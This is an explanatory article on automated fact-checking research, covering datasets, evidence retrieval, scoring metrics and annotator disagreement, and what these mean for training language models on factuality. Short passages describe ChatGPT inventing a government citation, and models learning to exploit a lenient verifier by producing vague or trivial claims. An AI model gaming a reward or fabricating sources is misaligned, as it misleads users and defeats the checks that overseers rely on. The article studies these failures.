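# Lessons from automated fact-checking research for training language models toward factual accuracy

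## What is automated fact-checking, and how does it bear on training language models?

Automated fact-checking is the branch of natural language processing that builds software to take a claim, find evidence and return a verdict. A claim is any statement that could in principle be checked against evidence, and evidence is the text, table or other record used to judge it. The work began as an aid to journalism. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check public statements by hand, and *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018) reports that a single claim can take them from under an hour to a few days. Developers of large language models have since adopted much the same methods to make the models' statements more accurate, or at least to measure how accurate they are.

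### One claim from start to finish

Before anyone can check a claim, someone has to pick it out of a speech or a news feed. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) calls this stage claim detection and describes two tests for it. The first is check-worthiness, meaning whether the general public would want to know if the statement is true. A figure for COVID-19 cases passes this test, but "water is wet" does not. The second is whether evidence is readily available. This rules out "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is a matter of taste. The claim "The United Kingdom has ten times Italy's number of immigrants", an example from *Fact Checking as a Conversation* (Vlachos, 2022), passes both tests.

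The next step is evidence retrieval. For this claim, the system retrieves a small table of immigrant numbers by country and year. It lists 5.03 million for Italy and 5.64 million for the United Kingdom in 2016, with similar figures for the two years before. Even with a table this small, the system must choose a year and decide who counts as an immigrant, because the claim specifies neither.

The third stage is the verdict. The British figure is about 1.1 times the Italian one, so the claim is false, or "refuted" in the terms most research datasets use. A model that reads a claim together with evidence and returns a verdict is called a verifier.

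The last step is the justification, which in Vlachos's example begins "We find no data to support this claim" and goes on to deny the tenfold ratio. The opening sentence understates the case against the claim, because the table refutes it. A lack of supporting data would warrant only the verdict "not enough evidence", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. Guo and colleagues argue that displaying the retrieved evidence is a poor justification by itself, since a reader also needs to know how the system got from the evidence to the verdict.

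Many real claims are harder to check. In a 2020 debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact rated the claim False. It found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic. It credited Obama and Biden with 916,000 if the count starts at the recovery from the Great Recession, which it considered the fairest comparison. Hardly anyone would defend "nothing", but the 916,000 figure depends on a judgement about when to start counting, which a retrieval system can't look up in a table.

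### From journalists' archives to language models

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, gave the field its first task definition and a dataset of 106 statements. They selected these from 221 that PolitiFact and Britain's Channel 4 had already checked, dropping claims about causes or the future, statements that did not concern facts, and cases where the journalists had relied on material that was not online. One of the stages they proposed, turning a claim into questions whose answers would settle it, reappeared nine years later in a much larger dataset.

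Two of their judgments look shrewd in hindsight. They left the journalists' written analyses out of the data because they noticed that the wording revealed the verdict, so a system could have predicted verdicts partly from tone. They also predicted that a classifier trained on claims and verdicts alone would probably fail, because a politician's sentence does not contain the knowledge needed to judge it.

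*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) in effect tests that prediction. Its dataset, LIAR, contains 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, each with one of six ratings from "pants on fire" to "true". Wang gave his models the words of each statement and, in some versions, details such as the speaker's party, job and past ratings, but no evidence. The best model gave the right rating 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating. A model given only the words was right 27.0% of the time, so the details about the speaker added almost nothing.

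A system trained on LIAR learns to predict PolitiFact's ratings, which are human judgments. Its training doesn't reward it for finding the truth where the checker was wrong or never looked. Adding evidence to the task narrows the gap between predicting ratings and finding the truth, but people still choose and label the evidence. A language model trained against a verifier that learned from human verdicts is likewise rewarded for matching human judgments, only less directly.

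A year later, *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset that required systems to give evidence as part of their answer. Its 185,445 claims were enough to train neural networks. The team reached that size by having people write claims instead of collecting them from public life.

In the first of two stages, an annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, along with the opening lines of the pages it linked to, and wrote claims that each stated a single fact. The annotator then altered those claims in up to six ways. The guidelines use the example "Barack Obama toured the UK". An annotator could rephrase it, negate it, substitute something similar (he visited France) or something of a different kind (he attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner), make it more specific (a state visit to London)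 or make it more general (he visited a country in the EU). Some alterations keep a claim true, many make it false, and others produce a claim that Wikipedia can neither confirm nor refute. Annotators found it hard to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this, but some of the pattern remained in the data and systems later exploited it.

In FEVER's second stage, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim supported, refuted, or "NotEnoughInfo". For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. The team advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim and to judge only from the marked sentences, not from their own knowledge. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but under this rule the team wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NotEnoughInfo,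 because a person can hold two citizenships. About one claim in six (16.82%) needed evidence from more than one sentence.

A system tested on FEVER has to return evidence sentences as well as a label, and for supported and refuted claims, a right label with the wrong sentences counts as an error. Thorne and colleagues built a simple system that chose the right label 50.91% of the time. Its score fell to 31.87% when they also required the right evidence. Part of that drop came from gaps in the answer key. Expert annotators with no suggested time limit found a good deal of evidence that the ordinary annotators had missed, and when the team checked 961 of the system's errors by hand, 210 involved new evidence that was not in the key.

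FEVER's claims are tidy and artificial, and later datasets returned to real ones. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) contains 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites, each paired with up to ten pages from a Google search. The sites used 165 labels. Some, such as "misattributed" and "grass roots movement!", don't fit on a scale from true to false, so the team trained a model to learn how the labels relate rather than merge them by hand. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims checked by 50 organisations, with questions and answers drawn from the web. It uses FEVER's three verdicts and adds a fourth for claims where the evidence conflicts or the speaker has cherry-picked it.

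By then large language models were replacing earlier verifiers. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) lists entries to a competition on this dataset, including some whose titles mention "open LLMs" or call fact-checking "a simple RAG task". In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and a language model writes its output from them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* and found such models being used to predict verdicts, produce artificial training data and grade other systems' output.

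The new verifiers still need evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that, on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 53.2% accurate without evidence, while InFact, a system that uses the same model with a store of web articles, was 72.4% accurate. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, so the gap between the two results is more informative than either figure.

### How to read the scores

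Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. This measure is simple but easy to inflate. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted claims and 35,639 without enough evidence to judge. A program that answered "supported" every time would be 55% accurate on it.

Macro F1 guards against this. For each label, precision (P) is the fraction of claims given that label for which it is correct, and recall (R) is the fraction of claims that should have the label that were given it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "supported" has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.71. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.24. Augenstein and colleagues reported a best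 macro F1 of 49.2% on MultiFC. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each label, so plain accuracy is a fair measure there.

Kappa is a measure of agreement between people, and one needs it because the answer key comes from people. Suppose that two annotators label 100 claims, that each calls 80 of them supported and 20 refuted, and that they agree on 80. That sounds good. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

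κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. FEVER's annotators reached 0.68, measured with a version of kappa for groups larger than two, and AVeriTeC's reached 0.62. Wang reports 0.82 for LIAR, but there the second readers saw the journalist's finished analysis and decided whether they agreed with it, which makes agreement much easier. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the annotators are right, since they can make the same mistake.

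### Three uses in language models

Verifiers now have three uses with language models. The first is in reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program gives it a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of whatever kinds of answer score highly. This is repeated many times. A factuality reward depends on how well the claims in the answer hold up when checked.

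Verifiers also check retrieval-grounded answers, which a model writes from documents fetched for the question, usually with citations. A verifier can test whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, before or after the user sees the answer.

Developers also use automated fact-checking to evaluate language models. Software splits a long answer into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and a verifier checks each claim separately. Developers then compare models by factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that the verifier finds supported.

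The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on where it is used. In an evaluation, it makes the score slightly wrong. In a cited answer, it lets a bad sentence through or blocks a good one. In training, the model learns from it, and if the verifier makes the same mistake consistently, the model can learn to rely on that mistake.

### Truth, support and honesty

A verifier checks whether a source supports a claim, which is different from checking whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" for this reason, since Wikipedia is one source among many. They found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st largest in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. A verifier could find support for either rank, but at most one can be true for any one date and way of measuring. Guo and colleagues note in their survey that most systems assume a trusted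 source and in effect define veracity as coherence with it. Thorne and Vlachos add that automated systems rarely assess whether the source is trustworthy, although journalists treat that as a necessary first step.

Honesty is a separate property, which concerns whether a speaker's assertions match what the speaker believes. Someone who repeats an outdated figure in good faith is honest but wrong, and someone who means to deceive can say something true by accident. Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is disputed. Even if they do, a verifier that receives only a claim and some evidence has no access to them. A factuality reward can therefore make a model's statements better supported, and probably truer if the sources are good, but it doesn't directly measure the model's honesty.

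### Where the older setting differs

Fact-checkers choose to check claims that somebody has reason to doubt. No rating in the LIAR dataset covers more than 2,638 of the 12,836 statements, so at most about a fifth were rated plain "true". A language model's answer to an ordinary question may contain dozens of claims, most of them mundane and, with a good model, most of them correct.

A verifier's rejections become less reliable when fewer of the claims it checks are false. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If half of 1,000 claims are false, it rejects 500, of which 450 are false. If only 5% are false, it rejects 140, of which 45 are false. About two thirds of its rejections are now mistakes, even though its error rates haven't changed, so as a training signal it would penalise more true statements than false ones. An accuracy figure from a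 dataset of disputed political claims is therefore a poor guide to how the same verifier will perform on a model's biography of a minor composer.

Reinforcement learning changes the claims a verifier has to check. The statements in LIAR stayed the same however often researchers tested against them, and the politicians who made them were not wording them to suit Wang's classifier. If a verifier is lenient towards vague statements, or towards safe and trivial ones, training will tend to produce more of them. The verifier then has to judge a mix of claims on which nobody has measured its accuracy.

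## How does a checker find evidence, and when is there none to find?

A verifier can only judge the passages it receives, so its verdicts depend on an earlier search, which may fail. That search was fairly easy in FEVER because annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia pages, and a claim often named the subject of the page needed to check it. Claims from public life contain fewer clues about where to look, and for some false ones, no document states the opposite.

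### Ranking passages

Many systems start with BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search. It scores a document d against a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / (f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k and b are constants the developer sets. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain. Among articles about vaccines, a match on "squalene" counts for far more than a match on "vaccine". The fraction rises with f but levels off, so repeating one word fifty times adds little more to a document's score than repeating it a few times. BM25 is fast and works well for names, but it doesn't match synonyms, so a search for "unemployed" misses a document that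 only says "jobless".

Dense retrieval addresses that weakness. A neural network is trained to convert texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system computes an embedding for each passage in advance, converts the query in the same way and returns the passages with the closest embeddings, which lets it find paraphrases. But two sentences that differ only in a year or a city can also have similar embeddings, and sometimes the year is the only part of a claim in dispute.

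A reranker is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. Running one over a whole collection would take too long, so developers apply it to a shortlist. The original AVeriTeC baseline, by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, kept the 100 sentences with the best BM25 scores and, for each sentence, generated a question that it would answer. A small language model then picked the three most relevant question-answer pairs.

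Reranking can also add variety. The system that Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, describe fetches the 40 passages nearest to the claim and keeps ten. At each step it takes the passage with the highest value of

0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

so that ten copies of one news-agency story don't fill the list.

Retrieving longer passages also helps. When Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) retrieved ten items per claim in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, whole documents covered 52.2% of the human annotators' evidence and single sentences covered 37.4%. Ullrich and Drchal likewise credit their results mainly to long inputs of up to 60,000 characters per claim, or about 33 pages.

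### AVeriTeC and the case for asking questions

AVeriTeC has become a standard test for this kind of search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and dropped 1,339 that were duplicates, dead links or behind paywalls. For each remaining article, one annotator extracted the main claim and added the context needed to check it, such as who "we" refers to in "We have 21 million unemployed." A second annotator used the article to turn the journalist's reasoning into questions, then answered them from web pages that predated the claim, without using the article itself as a source. This annotator then chose a verdict.

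Another annotator chose a verdict from only the claim, the questions and the answers, without seeing the article. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If their verdicts also differed, the team discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round.

This blind check is the most useful idea in the dataset. A journalist's verdict may rest on a phone call or background knowledge that isn't in the list of sources. If someone else reaches the same verdict from the listed evidence alone, that evidence is at least enough to persuade someone. The check can't show that the sources are right, and careful annotators still disagree about many verdicts. But it would be easy to apply to retrieval-grounded answers by giving a reader the cited passages without the model's answer and seeing what the reader concludes.

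One AVeriTeC claim, from the American politician Morgan Griffith in 2020, is that the USA had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators asked for the 2007 total (7,371 million metric tons), the 2017 total (6,472.3 million) and whether emissions rose after 2017. Emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A search for the claim's own words would probably return pages about falling emissions, so a checker has to think of asking about a rise in order to find it.

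Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 claims by hand to see how the choice of questions affected the search for evidence. Google searches using the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for nine of them. Using the annotators' questions as queries would have found it for 16. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) found that searching for the claim alone gave complete evidence for only six of the same 20. The sample is so small that the difference between six and nine could be luck, though the difference between six and 16 is less likely to be.

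*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* reports that many of the top-scoring teams in the 2024 competition called question writing essential for good retrieval. Some teams also gained from searching in rounds, basing each new question on what the previous search had found.

Writing questions also helped a system's score, because the metric compared its output with the annotators' question-answer pairs. The developers of InFact, the 2024 winner, therefore adapted an existing system to write such pairs. *DEFAME* (2024) reports that the original and adapted versions were about equally accurate on the development set.

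The other complication is that the 2025 winner, Ullrich and Drchal's system, searches with the claim itself. However, it searched a "knowledge store" of about 1,000 web addresses per claim that the organisers had gathered beforehand. They had included the annotators' questions and answers among their Google queries, and had added the annotators' own source pages to make sure the evidence was there. Much of the question writing was therefore done before the system started. Instead of searching with the claim, the 2025 runner-up, from Yoon and colleagues, has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then looks for real pages that resemble it.

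A system may therefore score higher with a knowledge store than it would if it had to search the open web. The difference need not be large, since Papelo, a team that used live Google searches in 2024, came fifth of 21. The store also had faults. Papelo found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the organisers' software had failed to extract the text of at least one page the annotators relied on.

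### No credit without evidence

AVeriTeC's main score keeps FEVER's principle that a right verdict counts only if the system also found adequate evidence. For N claims,

score = (1/N) × Σ [verdict is correct] × [evidence score ≥ threshold]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues give an example of what the rule guards against. One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens supplies 535% of a person's daily vitamin K and 112% of their vitamin A. ChatGPT, working without a search engine, correctly labeled the claim "supported" but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. A training reward based only on the verdict would have rewarded this answer despite the invented citation. On verdicts alone, ChatGPT beat the baseline, with a macro F1 of 0.39 against 0.23. When the evidence also counted, it scored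 below the baseline, at 0.10 against 0.15.

It is hard to decide what counts as adequate evidence. FEVER could compare sentence numbers, because all its evidence came from one copy of Wikipedia. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words. AVeriTeC first used METEOR, a machine-translation measure of word overlap between two texts. The scoring program matched each of the annotators' question-answer pairs with at most one of the system's, choosing the matches that gave the greatest total overlap, and divided that total by the number of annotators' pairs. Evidence needed a score of at least 0.25 to count as adequate.

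Word overlap is a poor guide to whether evidence is good. Two annotators worked separately on a claim about drinking in South Africa. One found that the country ranked ninth out of 53 African countries in 2016, and the other found that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Either fact can help to compare South Africa with other countries, but the two texts share few words. On 100 claims that the team annotated twice, one annotator's evidence scored on average only 0.22 for overlap with the other's, which is below the pass mark set for the systems.

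The 2024 competition confirmed that the METEOR-based score was a poor measure of evidence quality. Participants rated 278 samples of the systems' evidence, and the score's correlation with their ratings was 0.005 for coverage (how much of the reference evidence a sample contained) and 0.008 for relevance. The organisers also found that submitting two extra copies of every question raised the baseline's evidence score by two points. In one case, a system's evidence gave figures that contradicted the reference evidence but scored highly because the wording was similar.

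For 2025 the organisers switched to a method that Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, had developed. A language model splits both sets of evidence into atomic facts and checks each fact against the other set:

precision = (retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports) / (all retrieved facts)

recall = (reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports) / (all reference facts)

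Suppose the annotators' evidence contains four facts, and a system returns ten facts that together support three of those four, so recall is 0.75. If only three of the system's ten facts appear in the annotators' evidence, precision is 0.3. The competition used recall alone, with a threshold of 0.5, so that systems would not lose credit for including useful background.

Ev2R handles rewording well. If a system wrote that only eight of 53 African countries drank more than South Africa in 2016, it should get credit for the ninth-place ranking. But the figure of 7.1 litres does not support that ranking, so a system that returned only this figure would still have a recall of zero. The new metric therefore fixes only half of the problem in the South African example. In the Ev2R paper, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a reference can underrate evidence that is correct but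 different. To compensate, their full scorer gives half the weight to a separate model's confidence in the right verdict after it reads the retrieved evidence. The competition left that half out, but the correlation with human ratings of coverage still rose to about 0.40, which is a real improvement but far too low for the metric to replace human judges.

### Why 63% and 33% are not comparable

| Year | Test claims | Winner | Baseline | Evidence measure and threshold | Limits on systems |
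|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,200, text only | 63% | 11% | METEOR, 0.25 | no hardware limit |
| 2025 | 1,000 new, text only | 33.17% | 20.23% | Ev2R recall, 0.5 | one GPU with 23 GB of memory, an average of one minute per claim, open-weight models |
| 2026 | 352, image and text | 54.55% | 11.36% | Ev2R recall extended to images, 0.3 | no hardware limit |

The winning scores were much lower in 2025 than in 2024, but this doesn't show that automated fact-checking got worse, because nearly everything about the test had changed. The claims were new, all of them from 2024, and 38.8% were numerical, a type on which every system did badly. Systems had to run within hardware and time limits and use models that anyone can download, which ruled out the large commercial models behind most of the leading 2024 entries. The evidence metric was also new.

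Ullrich and Drchal reprint the organisers' scores for the same 2025 submissions under both metrics, which isolates the effect of that last change. Their own system scored 41% under the old metric and 33% under the new one. The baseline scored 50% under the old metric, ahead of every team in their table, but 20% under the new one, tied for last place.

The limits on models may have mattered less. When the 2025 organisers replaced Qwen3-14B in the winning system with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.9%. This is weak evidence, because nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o and Qwen3 is recent enough that its training data may have included some of the test claims. Still, the result gives no sign that using the smaller model lowered the winning system's score.

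The 2026 competition moved to claims that combine an image with text, drawn from a new dataset of 1,297 claims. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that all the teams that described their systems went beyond the baseline's plain BM25 search. Some teams generated questions but did not use them for retrieval, and no team ran a controlled comparison. Cao and colleagues therefore leave open whether questions help find evidence for such claims, a more cautious position than the leading teams took in 2024.

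### When nobody has published the counter-evidence

Better search helps only if the evidence exists. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, an American site that investigates rumours. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites, and studied how journalists had refuted the other 75. In 20 cases, the journalists found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49, the refutation depended on knowing what the claimant had relied on. The journalists rejected five claims because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and refuted one using only expert statements.

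FEVER's claim that "Telemundo is an English-language television network" belongs with the 20. A checker can refute it with a page that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network, regardless of who made the claim or why.

One claim held that producing COVID-19 vaccines could mean killing half a million sharks. Official bodies are unlikely to have published a statement refuting it, because nobody had a reason to write one before the rumour spread. The fact-checkers instead asked why anyone would make the claim, and found that it assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. They refuted the claim by showing that this assumption was false. A document about vaccine ingredients doesn't mention sharks, so a checker can use it as evidence against the claim only by knowing that the claim depends on squalene.

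Glockner and colleagues call this link the source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for making the claim. Of the 49 cases that needed it, 35 relied on evidence about the claimant's reasoning and 14 on showing that the original source was not credible, such as a satirical article that called a terrorist Barack Obama's cousin. A system that searches by content alone faces a circular problem, because it has to know that the claim is false to recognise the source it came from, but needs that source to show that the claim is false. A search engine may avoid this problem by returning a published fact-check of the same claim, but that is leaked evidence, which doesn't yet exist for a new claim.

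The same gap appears in UKP-Snopes, a dataset of evidence snippets from Snopes articles. Annotators found no stance towards the claim in 45.5% of the snippets, although professional fact-checkers had thought them worth including. The shark case suggests why, since a list of vaccine ingredients has no stance on a claim about sharks. A verifier that compares snippets with the claim one at a time would discard that list, even though the fact-check relied on it.

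These proportions come from false claims chosen by two English-language organisations, which favour harmful and widely shared ones. Assigning each claim a single main strategy also took some judgement, although two of the researchers agreed on nine of the ten relevant claims in a pilot. Some claims are harder to check than they look. For example, no comparable official statistics existed for a claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women, so the fact-checkers refuted it by tracing its figures to a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency.

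Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly answer this objection. They concede that AVeriTeC offers no explicit source guarantee, but they record who made each claim and argue that questions and answers can then recover the underlying reasons. This clearly works for some claims, such as the claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement. Asking whether the letter was genuine leads to Scoopertino, a website that publishes invented news about Apple, which discredits the claim. The organisers' searches for the knowledge store also included queries about where a claim came from.

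The reply shows that a dataset can record this kind of reasoning, which UKP-Snopes did not, but it doesn't show that a system can produce the reasoning unaided. AVeriTeC's annotators wrote their questions with the finished fact-check in front of them, so they already knew any facts the reasoning depended on, such as the one about squalene. That knowledge could explain the gap between nine and 16 claims in the small search test, but so could better-phrased questions.

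An empty search can be evidence against a claim. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a search would find support for it 95% of the time if it were true and never if it were false. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 5% (0.025 / 0.525). If the search would find support for a true claim only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44% (0.40 / 0.90). An empty search is therefore stronger evidence against a claim that half a million sharks died, which would have made the news, than against a claim about a minor composer's birthplace, which might appear only in a single book that nobody has scanned.

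AVeriTeC systems do badly at this distinction. Their average score on "not enough evidence" claims was 0.06 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025. The label is rare, so ignoring it barely lowers a system's overall score, and Papelo stopped its system from using it because the model predicted it too often. In 60% of the cases where human raters in 2024 judged a system's evidence insufficient for a verdict, the system had answered "refuted".

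Many of a language model's errors are like the Telemundo example, since a wrong birth year conflicts with any page that gives the right one. But if the model invents a court case or quotation, a checker may have only an empty search to go by, because nobody has published a denial and there is no claimant whose reasoning it could trace. A search for an obscure but true statement can also come back empty, so a reward based on a verifier that treats missing evidence as refutation would penalise the true statement as well as the invention.

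## Why do careful annotators disagree about verdicts?

Two people can read the same claim and evidence with equal care and choose different verdicts. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, but often the claim or the labelling rules allow more than one interpretation, and the dataset records whichever one its annotators happened to prefer.

### What leaves a verdict open

Vague wording is the most obvious cause. After the betting company Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet about Newcastle United, a spokesperson said that it had been a joke and that no offence was meant. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes this case as ambiguous because some readers would take the statement as an apology and others wouldn't.

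Other claims lack context. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. They turned yes-or-no search queries into 10,987 claims and had annotators compare each with sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, typically because the answer varied with place or time.

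Annotators can disagree when the evidence is complete only for readers with certain background knowledge. One document in Seo and colleagues' collection lists the consonants of the Araona language in phonetic symbols, and the claim to check is that the language uses the Spanish ñ. Anyone who can read the phonetic symbol for ñ will find the claim supported. FEVER's rule against using outside knowledge makes verdicts more uniform but also produces odd ones, such as not rejecting the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

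Rounding is a smaller source of disagreement. If a figure is 1,000.3 in a document and is rounded to 1,000 in a statement, the verdict depends on how much precision the annotator thinks the context needs.

Sources can also conflict. For example, one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st and another ranked it 42nd. A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out. Morgan Griffith's claim about falling US emissions didn't mention the rise in 2018. Whether that makes the claim misleading depends on what listeners needed to know, which more evidence about emissions won't settle.

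Thorne, Glockner and colleagues also found that their annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 sections, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248. They disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient roughly five times as often as about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Agreement was much better on the opening section of an article (a kappa of 0.522) than overall (0.361). FEVER took all its evidence from opening sections, which probably helped its annotators agree.

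### Two kappas for the same 100 claims

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619 by one formula and 0.503 by another for the 100 AVeriTeC claims that two sets of annotators checked. Both formulas use the same verdicts but rest on different assumptions about how often people would agree by chance.

The 0.619 is a free-marginal kappa, which assumes that a guesser would use each of the four labels equally often. Two guessers would then agree a quarter of the time. Working backwards, the annotators must have agreed on about 71% of the claims:

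(0.714 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.619

The 0.503 is a Fleiss kappa, which assumes that guessers would use the labels in the proportions the annotators used. Since around 60% of AVeriTeC claims are refuted, two such guessers would often agree. The published figure implies that they would do so about 42.5% of the time:

(0.714 − 0.425) / (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.503

Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer the free-marginal version because their labels are so unbalanced. This is reasonable, since Fleiss's formula can give a low score when one label dominates, even if annotators agree on nearly everything. But FEVER's 0.68 is a Fleiss kappa, so the comparable AVeriTeC figure is 0.503, and the gap between artificial and real claims is wider than 0.68 against 0.62 would suggest. Some of the disagreement on AVeriTeC also arises because each set of annotators searched for its own evidence.

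AVeriTeC's organisers discard a claim if two successive pairs of annotators each fail to agree on its verdict, so all 100 claims had already passed this filter. If a pair agreed 95% of the time on clear claims and 30% of the time on contested ones, and the two rounds were independent, 99.75% of the clear claims would survive but only 51% of the contested ones. If contested claims made up 20% of the original pool, they would then make up about 11% of the dataset. The contested claims that remain each carry a single verdict, with no record that annotators had trouble agreeing on it.

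The filter is meant to remove claims with too little evidence, but it also removes claims on which well-informed readers disagree.

"Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" is probably the verdict most exposed to this filter, because annotators have to judge how much an omission matters. It made up 7.6% of the original development set, 4.1% of the 2024 test set and 1.7% of the 2025 test set, or 17 claims in 1,000. The organisers used the discard rule throughout, so it can't explain the decline by itself. Changes in the claims and in how annotators were chosen could also have contributed. Between 2024 and 2025, numerical claims rose from 24.3% to 38.8% of the test set, and claims about causes fell from 16.1% to 8.1%. Akhtar and colleagues also screened their annotators for 2025, partly on whether they matched more than half of the verdicts on practice claims from the 2024 set.

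A system that never uses the label now loses at most 1.7 points of accuracy, so the benchmark gives developers almost no incentive to detect misleading truths. Verifiers did this poorly from the start. Even with the annotators' own evidence, Schlichtkrull and colleagues' original verdict model had an F1 of 0.15 on this label, compared with 0.74 on refuted claims. It chose the label whenever one answer seemed to support the claim and another seemed to refute it, so it often treated extra context as a contradiction.

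### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers also disagree, not just annotators without journalism training like AVeriTeC's. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only 77 statements overlapped, out of 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52 and describes that as well below the standard for coding in social science. The two outlets mostly agreed on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but agreed much less in the middle of the scale.

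A larger study reached a more cheerful conclusion. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match claims from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 that both had checked. The ratings differed for 228 of them, or 30.4%. Lee and colleagues then read those cases and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as "scam" or "satire" | 98 |
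| The two sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the fact to check was different | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The conclusions contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone." Ben Carson had written that anyone caught involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include any American, so they gave opposite ratings to the claim that he had said it about illegal immigrants.

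Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely. The sites probably do agree about the underlying facts, but their labels often differ. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, because salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. A dataset that copies its verdicts from the two sites will contain that difference even though the journalists agreed about the salaries. Merging the finer ratings into "real" and "fake" didn't help much, as 25.8% of the pairs of fact-checks still didn't match. Some of those pairs were about different claims (one said that five people died in the Capitol riot, the other that only one did), so the true rate of mismatch is lower. But the figures aren't corrected for chance, and two sites that mostly publish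 checks of false claims would often agree by accident.

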